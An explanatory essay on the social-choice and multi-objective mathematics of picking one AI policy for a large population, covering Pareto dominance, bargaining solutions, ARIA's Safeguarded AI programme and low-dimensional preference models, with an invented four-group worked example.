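# Choosing one AI policy for very many stakeholders when almost every policy is Pareto-optimal

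## The task: one policy, many stakeholders

Many AI systems make decisions that affect people who want different things. A controller that balances an electricity grid decides whose supply to cut in a shortage. A chatbot with millions of users follows one set of rules about which requests to refuse. Someone has to choose one policy for each system, and no choice will suit everyone. The problem belongs partly to social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and partly to multi-objective optimisation, which looks for solutions that score well on several measures at once.

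Both fields often begin by discarding every option that is worse for everyone than some other option. This usually leaves a short list when there are only a handful of parties, but with thousands or millions it discards almost nothing, so the choice needs another criterion.

### Terms and a running example

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the AI system does in each situation. A *stakeholder* is a person or group whose interests the policy must serve, and *n* is the number of stakeholders, which depends on who counts as one. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone the system affects, which often means the public at large. They add that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others', and that a democratic procedure should set those weights. If everyone affected counts, n for a grid controller is at least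 the number of people on the grid.

Each stakeholder assigns each policy a number, called its *utility* for that stakeholder. If the outcome is uncertain, the number is an expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A policy's *utility vector* lists these numbers, one for each stakeholder.

The numbers in this example are invented. A population of one million consists of four groups, and there are five candidate policies.

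| Policy | 50% group (500,000 people) | 30% group (300,000) | 15% group (150,000) | 5% group (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Strictly, each row is a vector with a million entries, but four numbers are enough to describe it because members of the same group agree on the value of each policy.

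One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. For instance, C dominates a policy worth (5, 5, 6, 5) to the four groups, because C gives the two larger groups 6 each and leaves the two smaller groups' values unchanged. The test compares a stakeholder's value for one policy only with the same stakeholder's value for another, so it works even if nobody can tell whether one person's 8 means as much as another person's 8. A policy is *Pareto-optimal*, or efficient, if no available policy dominates it. The *frontier* is the set of utility vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies.

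All five policies in the table are Pareto-optimal, so the first filter removes none of them. A is the sole favourite of the 50% group, D of the 30% group and E of the 5% group, and any switch away from a group's sole favourite makes that group worse off. B is Pareto-optimal because only A gives the 50% group at least as much, and A gives the 30% group 4 instead of 7. C is Pareto-optimal because only E gives the 5% group at least as much, and E gives the 50% group 3 instead of 6. If the two larger groups were the only stakeholders, B would eliminate both C and E.

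A *lottery* is a random choice among policies, and each stakeholder values it at its expected utility. A fair coin toss between A and E is worth (6.5, 3.5, 5, 4.5). Lotteries allow many compromises that no single policy in the table offers, but a lottery between two efficient policies may not be efficient. For example, C dominates a fair coin toss between B and E, which is worth (5, 5, 6, 5).

No lottery over the five policies dominates any of them, and we can prove this with weighted sums. If we multiply the four columns by 2, 1, 1 and 2 and add up each row, C scores 34, ahead of E with 33, D with 30, B with 29 and A with 28. A lottery's score is an average of its policies' scores, so any lottery that gives a policy other than C a chance scores below 34. To dominate C, it would have to score above 34. The same argument works for A with the weights (3, 1, 1, 1), B with (3, 3, 1, 1), D with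 (1, 3, 1, 1) and E with (1, 1, 1, 3). We use the weights only for the proof, not to judge how much each group matters.

In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* lists what each stakeholder gets if the parties don't reach an agreement. In the example it is 0 for everyone, so every group gains from every policy. If the 5% group could instead count on 3 without an agreement, A and B would leave it worse off than having no deal, and D would give it no reason to agree.

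A *bargaining solution* is a rule for choosing one point on the frontier, given the available utility vectors and the disagreement point. The best-known rule, John Nash's, maximises the product of the stakeholders' gains over the disagreement point. Other rules pick other points, so when every available policy is Pareto-optimal, the outcome depends entirely on which rule the parties adopt.

Most AI systems act repeatedly, and the standard model for that is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. Stakeholder *i* receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$ each time this happens. The *occupancy measure* of a policy, $d(s,a)$, is the expected number of times the system takes action *a* in state *s* over the whole run (if the run has no end, later steps count for less). The stakeholder's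 utility is then $u_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$. Suppose a grid controller is expected to leave a district without power for 3 hours out of 100, and the district values an hour with power at 1 and an hour without at −10. Its utility is 97 − 30 = 67. Because the formula is linear in $d$, a lottery between two policies averages everybody's utilities as well as the occupancy measures. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) poses the many-person problem in this form, with one shared decision process and a different reward function for each individual. It works with the set of all achievable occupancy measures, which is a polytope (a flat-sided solid, usually in a great many dimensions).

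### Where the task comes from

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed giving this choice to software. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, from late 2022, he sketched a way to build a very capable AI system out of separate parts that people could inspect. One part would learn a formal model of the world from scientific data. AI services called elicitors would help people express what they want in the language of that model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, would then find policies that do well under various weightings of those wants.

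A "bargaining solver" then calculates each stakeholder's utility from deploying each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. The solver may randomise, so its output can be a lottery. The randomness is to come from a source that anyone can verify, which would keep one party from rigging the draw.

After the solver proposes a policy, stakeholders decide in a review stage whether to deploy it. They receive reports on the policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide by weighted majority vote or by some procedure that a weighted majority prefers. The forecast of a world without the policy would be a natural disagreement point.

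All of this takes the stakeholders and their utilities as given. Kolly and Segerie list the questions this leaves open in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of the plan that Dalrymple proofread. The stakeholders could be countries, religions, companies, generations, or people not yet born. Someone also has to decide who represents them, how much weight each one gets, and how to measure what each gains or loses in each scenario. These answers are inputs to the solver, which can't produce them. The choice of stakeholders also changes the size of the problem, because n is vastly larger in a bargain among citizens than in one among a few dozen governments.

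Dalrymple carried the idea into Safeguarded AI, a programme backed with £59 million by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme originally aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check mathematical proofs that another AI system will stay within agreed safety limits. In its founding document, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) warned that a working recipe for making AI systems provably obey any specification is risky if the specification ignores some of the people it affects. He therefore included a "sociotechnical gate", a set of processes through which diverse groups would deliberate about acceptable risk, receive suggested "quantitative bargaining solutions", and decide whether a system goes ahead.

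ARIA turned this into a research question in October 2024. In a call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. Among other problems, it asked which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. It gave two examples of suitable work:

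- ways to combine different people's "reach-avoid" specifications, which state what a system must achieve and what it must never do, into one score for a whole course of events;
- ways to explore the Pareto frontier with offline multi-objective reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data instead of live trials, and to find a policy that implements the bargaining solution "in a reasonable number of iterations".

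The second example is close to a technical description of what the bargaining solver has to do. It also assumes that exploring the frontier is a sensible way to reach the chosen policy, which is far from obvious with a million stakeholders.

The programme has since changed course. On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it would focus on general tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead of specialised AI systems, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. Dalrymple became a technical advisor and Nora Ammann took over as director. In May 2026, Ammann confirmed in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, that ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million into tooling. She said the programme had also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Applications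 now centre on cybersecurity, and in November 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page listed eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Despite these changes, Ammann still asks for quantitative bargaining solutions, and now wants them to work with partial or uncertain information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk. This is more realistic, since no one will ever know the complete utilities of a whole population. But the programme no longer includes the area that was to train certifiable policies, so it is now more likely to produce theory about how to choose a policy than a working solver.

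Some of that theory comes from a project called "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems" (ASPAI). It is one of six teams listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page as grant holders for the social side of the programme. The team, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, aims to develop methods for eliciting people's views on acceptable risks and safety conditions and combining them into specifications that a gatekeeper could use.

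*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026), which had ASPAI funding, shows what such a method can look like. It studies which options a society should consent to. Each person supplies a utility for every option and marks as acceptable those whose utility reaches a personal threshold. Utilities alone don't include this threshold. In the running example, the 15% group gets a utility of 2 from A, but the table doesn't show whether its members would be mildly disappointed with A or would refuse it outright.

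Dong and colleagues' method returns a set of options, which may include all, some or none of those considered. They give three grounds for excluding an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a decisively better option exists. Only the last resembles Pareto dominance, and the other two can exclude Pareto-optimal options. A later decision determines which of the remaining options takes effect.

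A bargaining solver has to make that later decision too, because the system can run only one policy, or one lottery over policies. What can narrow the choice when none of A, B, C, D and E is dominated? And can anyone compute a good policy without mapping the frontier first? Brute force won't work, because valuing just a thousand candidate policies for a million people takes a billion numbers, and a controller with two possible actions in each of 100 states has $2^{100}$ policies, about $10^{30}$, before counting lotteries.

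## Estimating how many candidate policies are Pareto-optimal

All five policies in the running example are Pareto-optimal, but the numbers are invented and could be unusual. To find out what is typical, we can give the candidates random utilities and count how many are Pareto-optimal.

### When stakeholders' utilities are independent

Suppose there are M candidate policies and n stakeholders. Each stakeholder's utilities are independent of everyone else's, and nobody is indifferent between two policies. For any two candidates P and Q, each stakeholder prefers P with probability 1/2, so all n prefer P with probability $2^{-n}$. There are M(M − 1) ways to pick a possible winner and a possible loser, so the expected number of dominating pairs is

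$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2^n}.$$

Every candidate that drops out loses in at least one such pair, so the expected number of dropouts can't exceed this figure. With 1,000 candidates, the formula gives about 0.95 pairs for 20 stakeholders and about 0.000001 for 40. For a million stakeholders, $2^{-n}$ is about $10^{-301{,}030}$.

Adding more candidates hardly helps dominance rule any out. In *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, Ilienko and Jin (2026) proved that dominated candidates disappear from large random lists once the number of stakeholders, n, passes $2\log_2 M$, where M is the number of candidates. This threshold is about 20 stakeholders for 1,000 candidates, and doubling the list raises it by only two. Near the threshold, the number of dominated candidates follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. With 1,000 candidates and 20 stakeholders, the chance that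 dominance removes nothing is therefore about 39%.

The pair count overstates the number of dropouts when there are few stakeholders, because one bad candidate can lose to hundreds of others. Barry O'Neill, a game theorist, found the exact expected number of survivors in *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981). An equivalent method adds stakeholders one at a time. Rank the candidates by the last stakeholder's utility. The candidate in place u can lose only to the u − 1 candidates above it, so it survives if none of them beats it for all the other n − 1 stakeholders. Every place is equally likely, so the probability $p_{n,M}$ that a given candidate is Pareto-optimal is

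$$p_{n,M} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u=1}^{M} p_{n-1,u}, \qquad p_{1,M} = \frac{1}{M}.$$

For 1,000 candidates this gives:

| Independent stakeholders | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of Pareto-optimal candidates | 7.5 | 29 | 157 | 401 | 765 | 999 |

For five candidates and four stakeholders, the same method gives about four Pareto-optimal policies on average, so the running example isn't far from what chance would produce.

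Textbook estimates often use a simpler formula, $(\ln M)^{n-1}/(n-1)!$, which is accurate when the number of stakeholders is fixed and the list of candidates is extremely long. It is much too low here. For seven stakeholders and 1,000 candidates, it gives 151 Pareto-optimal policies instead of 401. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives a better rule of thumb. It proves that a candidate's chance of being Pareto-optimal rises from near 0 to near 1 as n passes $\ln M$, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 candidates.

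In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) generated 30 random problems in which a solution is a string of ten binary choices, giving 1,024 solutions per problem. Each choice made a random contribution to each objective, and a solution's score on an objective was the average of its ten contributions. With two objectives, fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto-optimal. The share reached about half at seven objectives and exceeded 99% at 20. For 1,024 independent candidates, the recurrence predicts 0.7% at two objectives, 40% at seven and 99.9% at 20. The experiment's solutions aren't independent, since many share most of their choices, but the Pareto-optimal share rises at nearly the same number of objectives.

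The share of Pareto-optimal policies rises more slowly with the number of stakeholders when utilities are coarse. Suppose each stakeholder only approves or disapproves of a policy, with equal probability. Then P is at least as good as Q for a given stakeholder with probability 3/4, because ties are now possible. With 1,000 candidates and 40 stakeholders, the expected number of dominating pairs is about ten, compared with about one millionth when there are no ties. With 100 stakeholders, it falls below one millionth.

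Unanimous preferences also become rarer in simulated elections as the number of voters grows. In *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023), plurality voting failed to respect a unanimous preference in 63% of elections with three voters and six options. With ten or more voters, the failure rate was below 1% for every system tested, and it kept falling as voters were added because there were fewer unanimous preferences to violate.

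### When stakeholders partly agree

Independence is a strong assumption. It is false in the running example, where members of the same group agree completely. Even people from different groups usually share some opinions. For instance, nearly everyone prefers a grid controller that responds quickly to faults.

In a simple model of partial agreement, stakeholder i's utility for policy P is $u_i(P) = q(P) + e_i(P)$, where $q(P)$ is a quality that everyone values equally and $e_i(P)$ is a private taste. If all the $q(P)$ and $e_i(P)$ are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero, any two stakeholders' utilities have a correlation of 1/2.

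P dominates Q if its advantage in quality outweighs every stakeholder's private preference for Q:

$$q(P) - q(Q) > e_i(Q) - e_i(P) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The left side is one random number and the right side contains n more. All n + 1 are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The probability that P dominates Q is therefore exactly 1/(n + 1). This result holds whenever quality and private tastes have the same continuous distribution, even if it isn't normal.

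This is vastly larger than $2^{-n}$ but still small. With a million stakeholders and 10,000 candidates, the expected number of pairs in which one candidate dominates the other is 10,000 × 9,999 / 1,000,001, or about 100, so dominance removes at most about 1% of the candidates on average. The true share is lower because the few very low-quality candidates are each dominated by several others.

The result depends heavily on the balance between quality and taste. Let ρ be the correlation between two stakeholders' utilities, which in this model is the share of the variance that comes from quality. If we fix the quality gap between P and Q, the stakeholders' preferences become independent, so we can raise the probability that one person prefers P to the power n and then average over all possible gaps. This gives

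$$f(n,\rho) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(Z\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}\right)^{n}\right],$$

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. At ρ = 1/2 the square root is 1 and Φ(Z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the average is 1/(n + 1) again.

For other positive correlations, *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) shows that f behaves like $n^{1-1/\rho}$, apart from factors that depend on log n. Those factors matter even with a million stakeholders. At ρ = 0.8, the power alone gives 3%, while the formula above gives 0.8%. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026), a study of loans that tend to default together, finds the same leading power with similarly slow corrections. The table uses approximate values of the full formula.

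| Correlation ρ | Power of n | Chance that P dominates Q, with n = 1,000,000 | Expected dominating pairs among 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.5 | −1 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.008 | 800,000 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 5 million |

At a correlation of 0.8, dominance becomes useful because the very best candidates dominate most of the mediocre ones. A rough calculation suggests that this removes about two-thirds of the list, which still leaves more than 3,000 candidates. A correlation this high also requires people to agree on four-fifths of what makes policies better or worse. That is plausible if many of the candidates are badly designed, but much less so if they are all competent and differ in whose power they cut.

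Correlation between objectives can also be negative. In *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) examined all 262,144 solutions of random problems with two, three or five objectives. Varying the correlation between objectives changed the Pareto-optimal share by several orders of magnitude. For related problems with two objectives, *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012) reports an average of 672 solutions that no neighbouring solution dominates at a correlation of 0.9, and 82,093 at −0.9.

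The members of a large population can't all strongly disagree with each other, since two people who both disagree with a third tend to agree. If the preferences of every pair among n stakeholders have the same correlation, it can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is almost zero for a million people. But one policy dominates another only if no stakeholder ranks it lower, so most policies can be Pareto-optimal even when there is little disagreement on average. If just two stakeholders rank the candidates in exactly opposite orders, every candidate is Pareto-optimal, however much the other 999,998 people agree.

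Limited resources also create opposition between stakeholders. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) covers the case where a policy's utilities can't add up to more than a fixed total. Candidates arrive one at a time, and each counts as a record if no earlier one dominates it. With two stakeholders and 10,000 candidates spread evenly over the possible pairs of utilities, the paper's formula gives about 345 records, compared with about 49 if the two utilities were independent.

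### Real preferences and bad policies

At least in small groups, real preferences make fewer options Pareto-optimal than independence implies. In *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?*, Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016) drew random groups from data on people's actual preferences over sushi, university courses, books, films and three planning exercises, and compared the Pareto-optimal share of options with O'Neill's formula. The share matched the formula closely only in the exercise about organising a conference. In the others it grew more slowly as groups got larger, which Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues attribute partly to some options being popular with almost everyone. However, five of the seven data sets contain at most 24 people, so we can't infer from them how much slower the growth would be in a city or a country.

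Some policies are so bad that other policies dominate them however many stakeholders there are. Suppose we add a sixth policy to the running example that cuts power at random even when there is plenty, so it is worth (1, 1, 1, 0.5) to the four groups. All five original policies dominate it, and still would if each group had ten times as many members.

The normal model does not capture this because it puts no limit on private tastes. Among a million people, someone almost always has a private preference strong enough to outweigh a large difference in quality. If tastes could vary only between −1 and 1, a quality gap of more than 2 would guarantee dominance no matter how many people there were. The dominance rate would then level off above zero as the population grew.

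This can make dominance look more useful than it is. If 9,000 of 10,000 candidates are like the random power-cutter, dominance may remove 90% of the list but leave all 1,000 competent policies, which are the ones stakeholders disagree about.

### When policies are points in a space

In another standard model, each policy is a point in a space whose dimensions are features, such as the price of electricity and the size of the emergency reserve. Each person has an *ideal point* and prefers policies closer to it. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls these Euclidean preferences and compares the model to choosing a site for a single facility that everyone wants nearby.

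If every point in the space is available as a policy, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those in the *convex hull* of the ideal points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

To see why, first suppose a policy x is outside the hull. Moving from x to the nearest point of the hull brings the policy closer to every ideal point, so the new policy dominates x. Now suppose x is inside the hull and some other policy y dominates it. Every ideal point is then at least as close to y as to x. The points at least as close to y as to x form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, and x isn't in it. However, a half-space that contains all the ideal points also contains their hull, and therefore x. This is a contradiction, so no policy dominates x.

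Adding people can enlarge the hull of people's ideals but never shrink it. If the only feature is the size of the reserve and people's ideals range from 5% to 30% of demand, every reserve in that range is efficient. Adding a million people with ideals near 15% wouldn't change the range, but adding one person who wants 60% would more than double it. Eliminating dominated policies can therefore fail to narrow the choice even when everyone's preferences depend on the same single feature.

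### Measuring the problem in a real candidate set

None of these models will fit a real population exactly, so it is better to measure how often dominance occurs. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for their artificial problems by sampling pairs of solutions. If the objectives are independent, one solution in a pair dominates the other with probability $1/2^{n-1}$. They found rates close to this prediction and traced the small discrepancies to slight correlations that arose by chance when they generated the problems.

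The same check works for policies:

1. Draw two candidates at random and compare them for one randomly chosen stakeholder after another. Stop when one person has preferred each candidate, since neither can then dominate. If utilities are independent, this takes three people on average: the first picks a side, and it takes two more on average to find someone who disagrees.

2. Repeat this for many pairs, and record what share of them is still unanimous after 10, 100 and 1,000 people. Independent utilities give 0.2% after 10 people and practically nothing after 100. The model with equal shares of quality and taste gives 18%, 2% and 0.2%. If the share falls roughly like $n^{-a}$, the correlation is about 1/(1 + a). If it levels off, either some candidates are bad for everyone or the population has only a few distinct sets of interests.

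3. Estimate the share s of pairs in which one candidate dominates the other for the whole population. At most s(M − 1)/2 of the candidates can then drop out. For 10,000 candidates, finding no dominance in 1.5 million random pairs puts this limit below 1% with 95% confidence. If the limit comes out near or above 100%, it is useless, and each candidate needs testing against the whole list.

4. Remove the dominated candidates and measure again. A high rate in the first round and almost none in the second means that dominance was only clearing out bad policies.

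Sampling people introduces error, mostly in one direction. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues proved that if nobody is indifferent between options, an option that is Pareto-optimal for a subgroup stays Pareto-optimal when more people join, because every rival is still worse for someone in the subgroup. A sample can therefore overstate how many options are dominated but can't understate it. In the running example, a random sample of 20 people has a 36% chance of including nobody from the 5% group. D would then appear to dominate E, although E is that group's favourite.

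Lotteries create the opposite error, because a lottery can dominate a policy that no single candidate dominates. Suppose a policy is worth (6.2, 3, 4.5, 4) to the four groups. None of A to E dominates it, but a coin toss between A and E, worth (6.5, 3.5, 5, 4.5), is better for everyone. Such a lottery can't be found by comparing candidates in pairs, but it can be found by linear programming, with one unknown probability for each candidate and one condition for each stakeholder. The running example needs only four conditions, one for each group.

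## Checking whether many stakeholders amount to few objectives

Stakeholders may care about the same few features of the outcome and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Users of an electricity grid, for instance, may all care about price, outages and pollution. A million users would then disagree only about how to trade off three quantities. That could be a much smaller problem than the one considered in most of the estimates so far, which assume that each stakeholder has tastes nobody else shares.

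### Weights on shared features

Let $\phi(P)$ be the list of k feature values that policy P produces, and let stakeholder i's utility be the weighted sum $u_i(P) = w_i \cdot \phi(P)$. Replacing Q with P changes the features by $\delta = \phi(P) - \phi(Q)$, so P dominates Q exactly when

$$w_i \cdot \delta \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad w_i \cdot \delta > 0 \ \text{ for at least one } i.$$

Most of these million conditions are redundant. If two people both favour a change, so does anyone whose weights are a sum of positive multiples of theirs. All the weight vectors we can build this way from the population's weights form a *cone*, and dominance depends only on that cone.

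With two features and non-negative weights, people's weights form a wedge, and one policy is better than another for everyone exactly when it is better for the two people at the wedge's edges. Suppose those two people have weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). A policy that raises the first feature by 3 and lowers the second by 1 is worth 1.8 more to the first person and 0.2 more to the second, so it is better for all million people even though it is worse on one feature.

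*Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming* (Löhne and Zillmann, 2025) proves the general result for linear objectives. If every objective in a long list is a weighted sum of the same k independent objectives, we can replace the list with those k objectives and a cone that defines dominance, without changing the Pareto-optimal solutions.

If all the weights are non-negative, a policy that is at least as good on every feature is at least as good for every stakeholder. If each feature also matters to at least one stakeholder, every policy that is Pareto-optimal for the stakeholders is also Pareto-optimal on the features, so the problem is never harder than one with k objectives. With 1,000 candidates and five independent features, the average number of Pareto-optimal policies is at most 157 by the previous section's formula, however many stakeholders there are.

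But even with only two objectives, every policy can be efficient. Suppose a person's ideal reserve is $a$ and their utility from a reserve of size $x$ is $-(x-a)^2 = 2ax - x^2 - a^2$. Apart from the last term, which is the same for every policy, this is a weighted sum of two features, $x$ and $-x^2$, with non-negative weights $2a$ and 1. A larger reserve always raises the first feature and lowers the second, so no reserve dominates another on these features.

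### Opposed weights

Negative weights are a bigger problem. If one stakeholder has weights $w$ and another has $-w$, they rank the policies in opposite orders, so one policy can dominate another only if both stakeholders are indifferent between the two.

Dominance can disappear even when no two stakeholders have exactly opposite weights. In an example from Löhne and Zillmann, the weights amount to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). One person wants more of the first feature, another wants more of the second, and a third wants less of their total. Any change in the features makes at least one of them worse off, so no policy dominates another.

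Having few features is not enough to make dominance likely. If each person independently has weights $w$ or $-w$ with equal probability, each prefers P to Q with probability 1/2, so P dominates Q with probability $2^{-n}$. This is the same probability as for independent utilities, even with one feature.

Given estimates of the weights, a linear program can check whether any change in the features would benefit someone without harming anyone else. It searches for a change $\delta$ that satisfies $w_i \cdot \delta \ge 0$ for every stakeholder $i$ and $\sum_i w_i \cdot \delta = 1$. If no such change exists, there is no point in filtering by dominance. The program has only $k$ unknowns, so it remains manageable with very many stakeholders.

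### Fitting a low-dimensional model

In practice we have to estimate the features and weights from people's choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) models each user's preferences as a weighted sum of shared "base rewards", which are scores for a chatbot's answers. On PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 people's preferences between chatbot answers, returns diminished beyond six base rewards.

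Six is a rough figure. The method requires participants to judge the same prompts, but PRISM's participants didn't, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models imitate them and supply about 50 judgements per prompt. They also fixed the number of answers per user at 40, and estimating more weights takes more answers. Like others of its kind, the method assumes from the start that preferences have few dimensions. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), for example, states this assumption explicitly.

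Real choices are harder to predict. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar model to the choices of 1,286 PRISM participants, with about four training examples each. It correctly predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a single reward shared by everyone. The remaining 29% could come from missing dimensions, too little data or people answering inconsistently, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

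Other measurements give different numbers of dimensions, partly because they count different things:

- Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, report that 21 categories capture more than 89% of preference variation. They had a language model suggest reasons for 18,319 choices between chatbot answers, which produced 4,469 distinct labels. They grouped the labels and kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. The 89% is the share of labels that fall into these categories, so it doesn't measure how well 21 weights would predict anyone's choices.

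- Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, to find four main qualities that people value in AI conversations. They then had 23,404 people compare 28 models. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner.

The ties are a reason for caution when choosing a safety policy, since a dimension can explain very little of people's choices if the options they saw barely differed on it. The same dimension may still matter a great deal when the options are policies for refusing dangerous requests.

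None of these counts rules out opposed weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also built a dataset with seven attributes, such as length, and simulated 84 users, each with a preference on two attributes, such as "concise" or "verbose" for length. The users cover every combination, so each has an exact opposite. If every preference counts as a weight of +1 or −1, no answer dominates another, even though the data have only seven dimensions. Bose and colleagues require non-negative weights, but users could still be opposed, because one base reward could favour long answers and another short ones.

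A model can also fit the population well while misrepresenting a small group's preferences. Suppose a model describes the three larger groups in the running example perfectly but treats the 5% group as indifferent between all five policies. Across the whole population, it still accounts for 94% of the variance in utility between policies. Yet in this model D dominates E, the 5% group's favourite.

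### Dropping redundant objectives

The next option is to leave people's utilities unchanged but remove any that can't affect the result. Löhne and Zillmann give a new proof of the classic rule that we can drop an objective if it is a sum of non-negative multiples of the ones we keep. For example, we can ignore a fifth group whose utility is always the average of the 50% and 30% groups' utilities. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) extends the rule to any objective that never falls when the others rise.

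The multiples have to be non-negative. Löhne and Zillmann give an example with three objectives in which the third is minus the sum of the other two. All points of a cube are Pareto-optimal, but if we drop the third objective, only the points on one edge are still Pareto-optimal.

An objective may also be redundant only for the policies currently on the list. In the running example without lotteries, we can drop either the 30% group or the 15% group and all five policies stay Pareto-optimal, but if we drop both, C dominates D. If we allow lotteries, dropping the 30% group alone eliminates B, because a coin toss between A and C is worth (8, 5, 4, 3) and B is worth (7, 7, 4, 2).

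When no objective is exactly redundant, we can still drop some if we accept a limited error. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (2022) describes two methods by Dimo Brockhoff and Eckart Zitzler. One finds the smallest set of objectives that keeps the error below a chosen limit, and the other finds the set of a chosen size with the smallest error. The error is the most that an option can be worse on a dropped objective than another option it appears to dominate on the kept ones. If we can keep only two groups in the running example, keeping the largest and the smallest gives the lowest error, which is 2. Keeping the two largest gives an error of 7, because A then appears to dominate E, although the 5% group gets 1 from A and 8 from E.

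Principal component analysis, a common way to compress data, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* notes that this isn't guaranteed to preserve dominance.

Exact reduction can save a lot of computing time. On random problems with 12 objectives built from two independent ones, Löhne and Zillmann's method typically took about 0.05% of the time needed to solve the original problem. However, their software couldn't handle cones that had lost a dimension, so they replaced any problem that produced one. Exactly opposed stakeholders produce such cones, so the timings don't cover them.

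### Merging people into groups

The running example already merges people who agree completely, which loses nothing, but merging people who disagree can eliminate good policies. Suppose we combine the three smaller groups into one and average their utilities, weighted by population.

| Policy | 50% group | Other three groups, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.1 |
| B | 7 | 5.6 |
| C | 6 | 5.9 |
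| D | 4 | 7.5 |
| E | 3 | 5.0 |

B, C and D now all dominate E. If we allow lotteries, choosing B with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3 dominates C, because it is worth 6 to the 50% group and about 6.2 to the merged group. Merging therefore eliminates E and C, the 5% group's first and second choices, and the most that group can get from any remaining policy is 3.

Merging can make an efficient policy look dominated, but not the reverse. A policy that is dominated before merging is still dominated afterwards, because an average rises when some of its parts rise and none fall.

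Which groups we merge matters. If we combine only the 15% and 5% groups, which both give E a utility of 8, all five policies remain Pareto-optimal, even with lotteries. But the merged group's utility for D is 6.75, so anyone who later chooses a policy from the merged figures would not see that D is worth only 3 to the 5% group.

Demographic groups are easy to form, but some demographic categories fit people's preferences better than others. Petrova and colleagues compared each group's ranking of the 28 AI models with the overall ranking. On average, a model's position shifted by 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Bose and colleagues warn that predefined categories can also overlook differences within a group. It is safer to group people by their measured preferences and then check which policies are no longer Pareto-optimal.

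The most drastic option is to merge all the stakeholders. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, did this to design a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. They asked 26 people from academic communities to choose between hypothetical results of the whole system, which differed in six outcomes: years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, the overall transplant rate, the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance hearts travel.

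Each respondent answered about 40 questions, from which an algorithm estimated how much weight that person gave to each outcome. The weights correctly predicted 76% of the answers in ten further comparisons per person. For the 13 respondents who explained their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82% correctly, while language models given the explanations predicted at most 79%. Weighted sums therefore seem a reasonable approximation here, although the sample is small.

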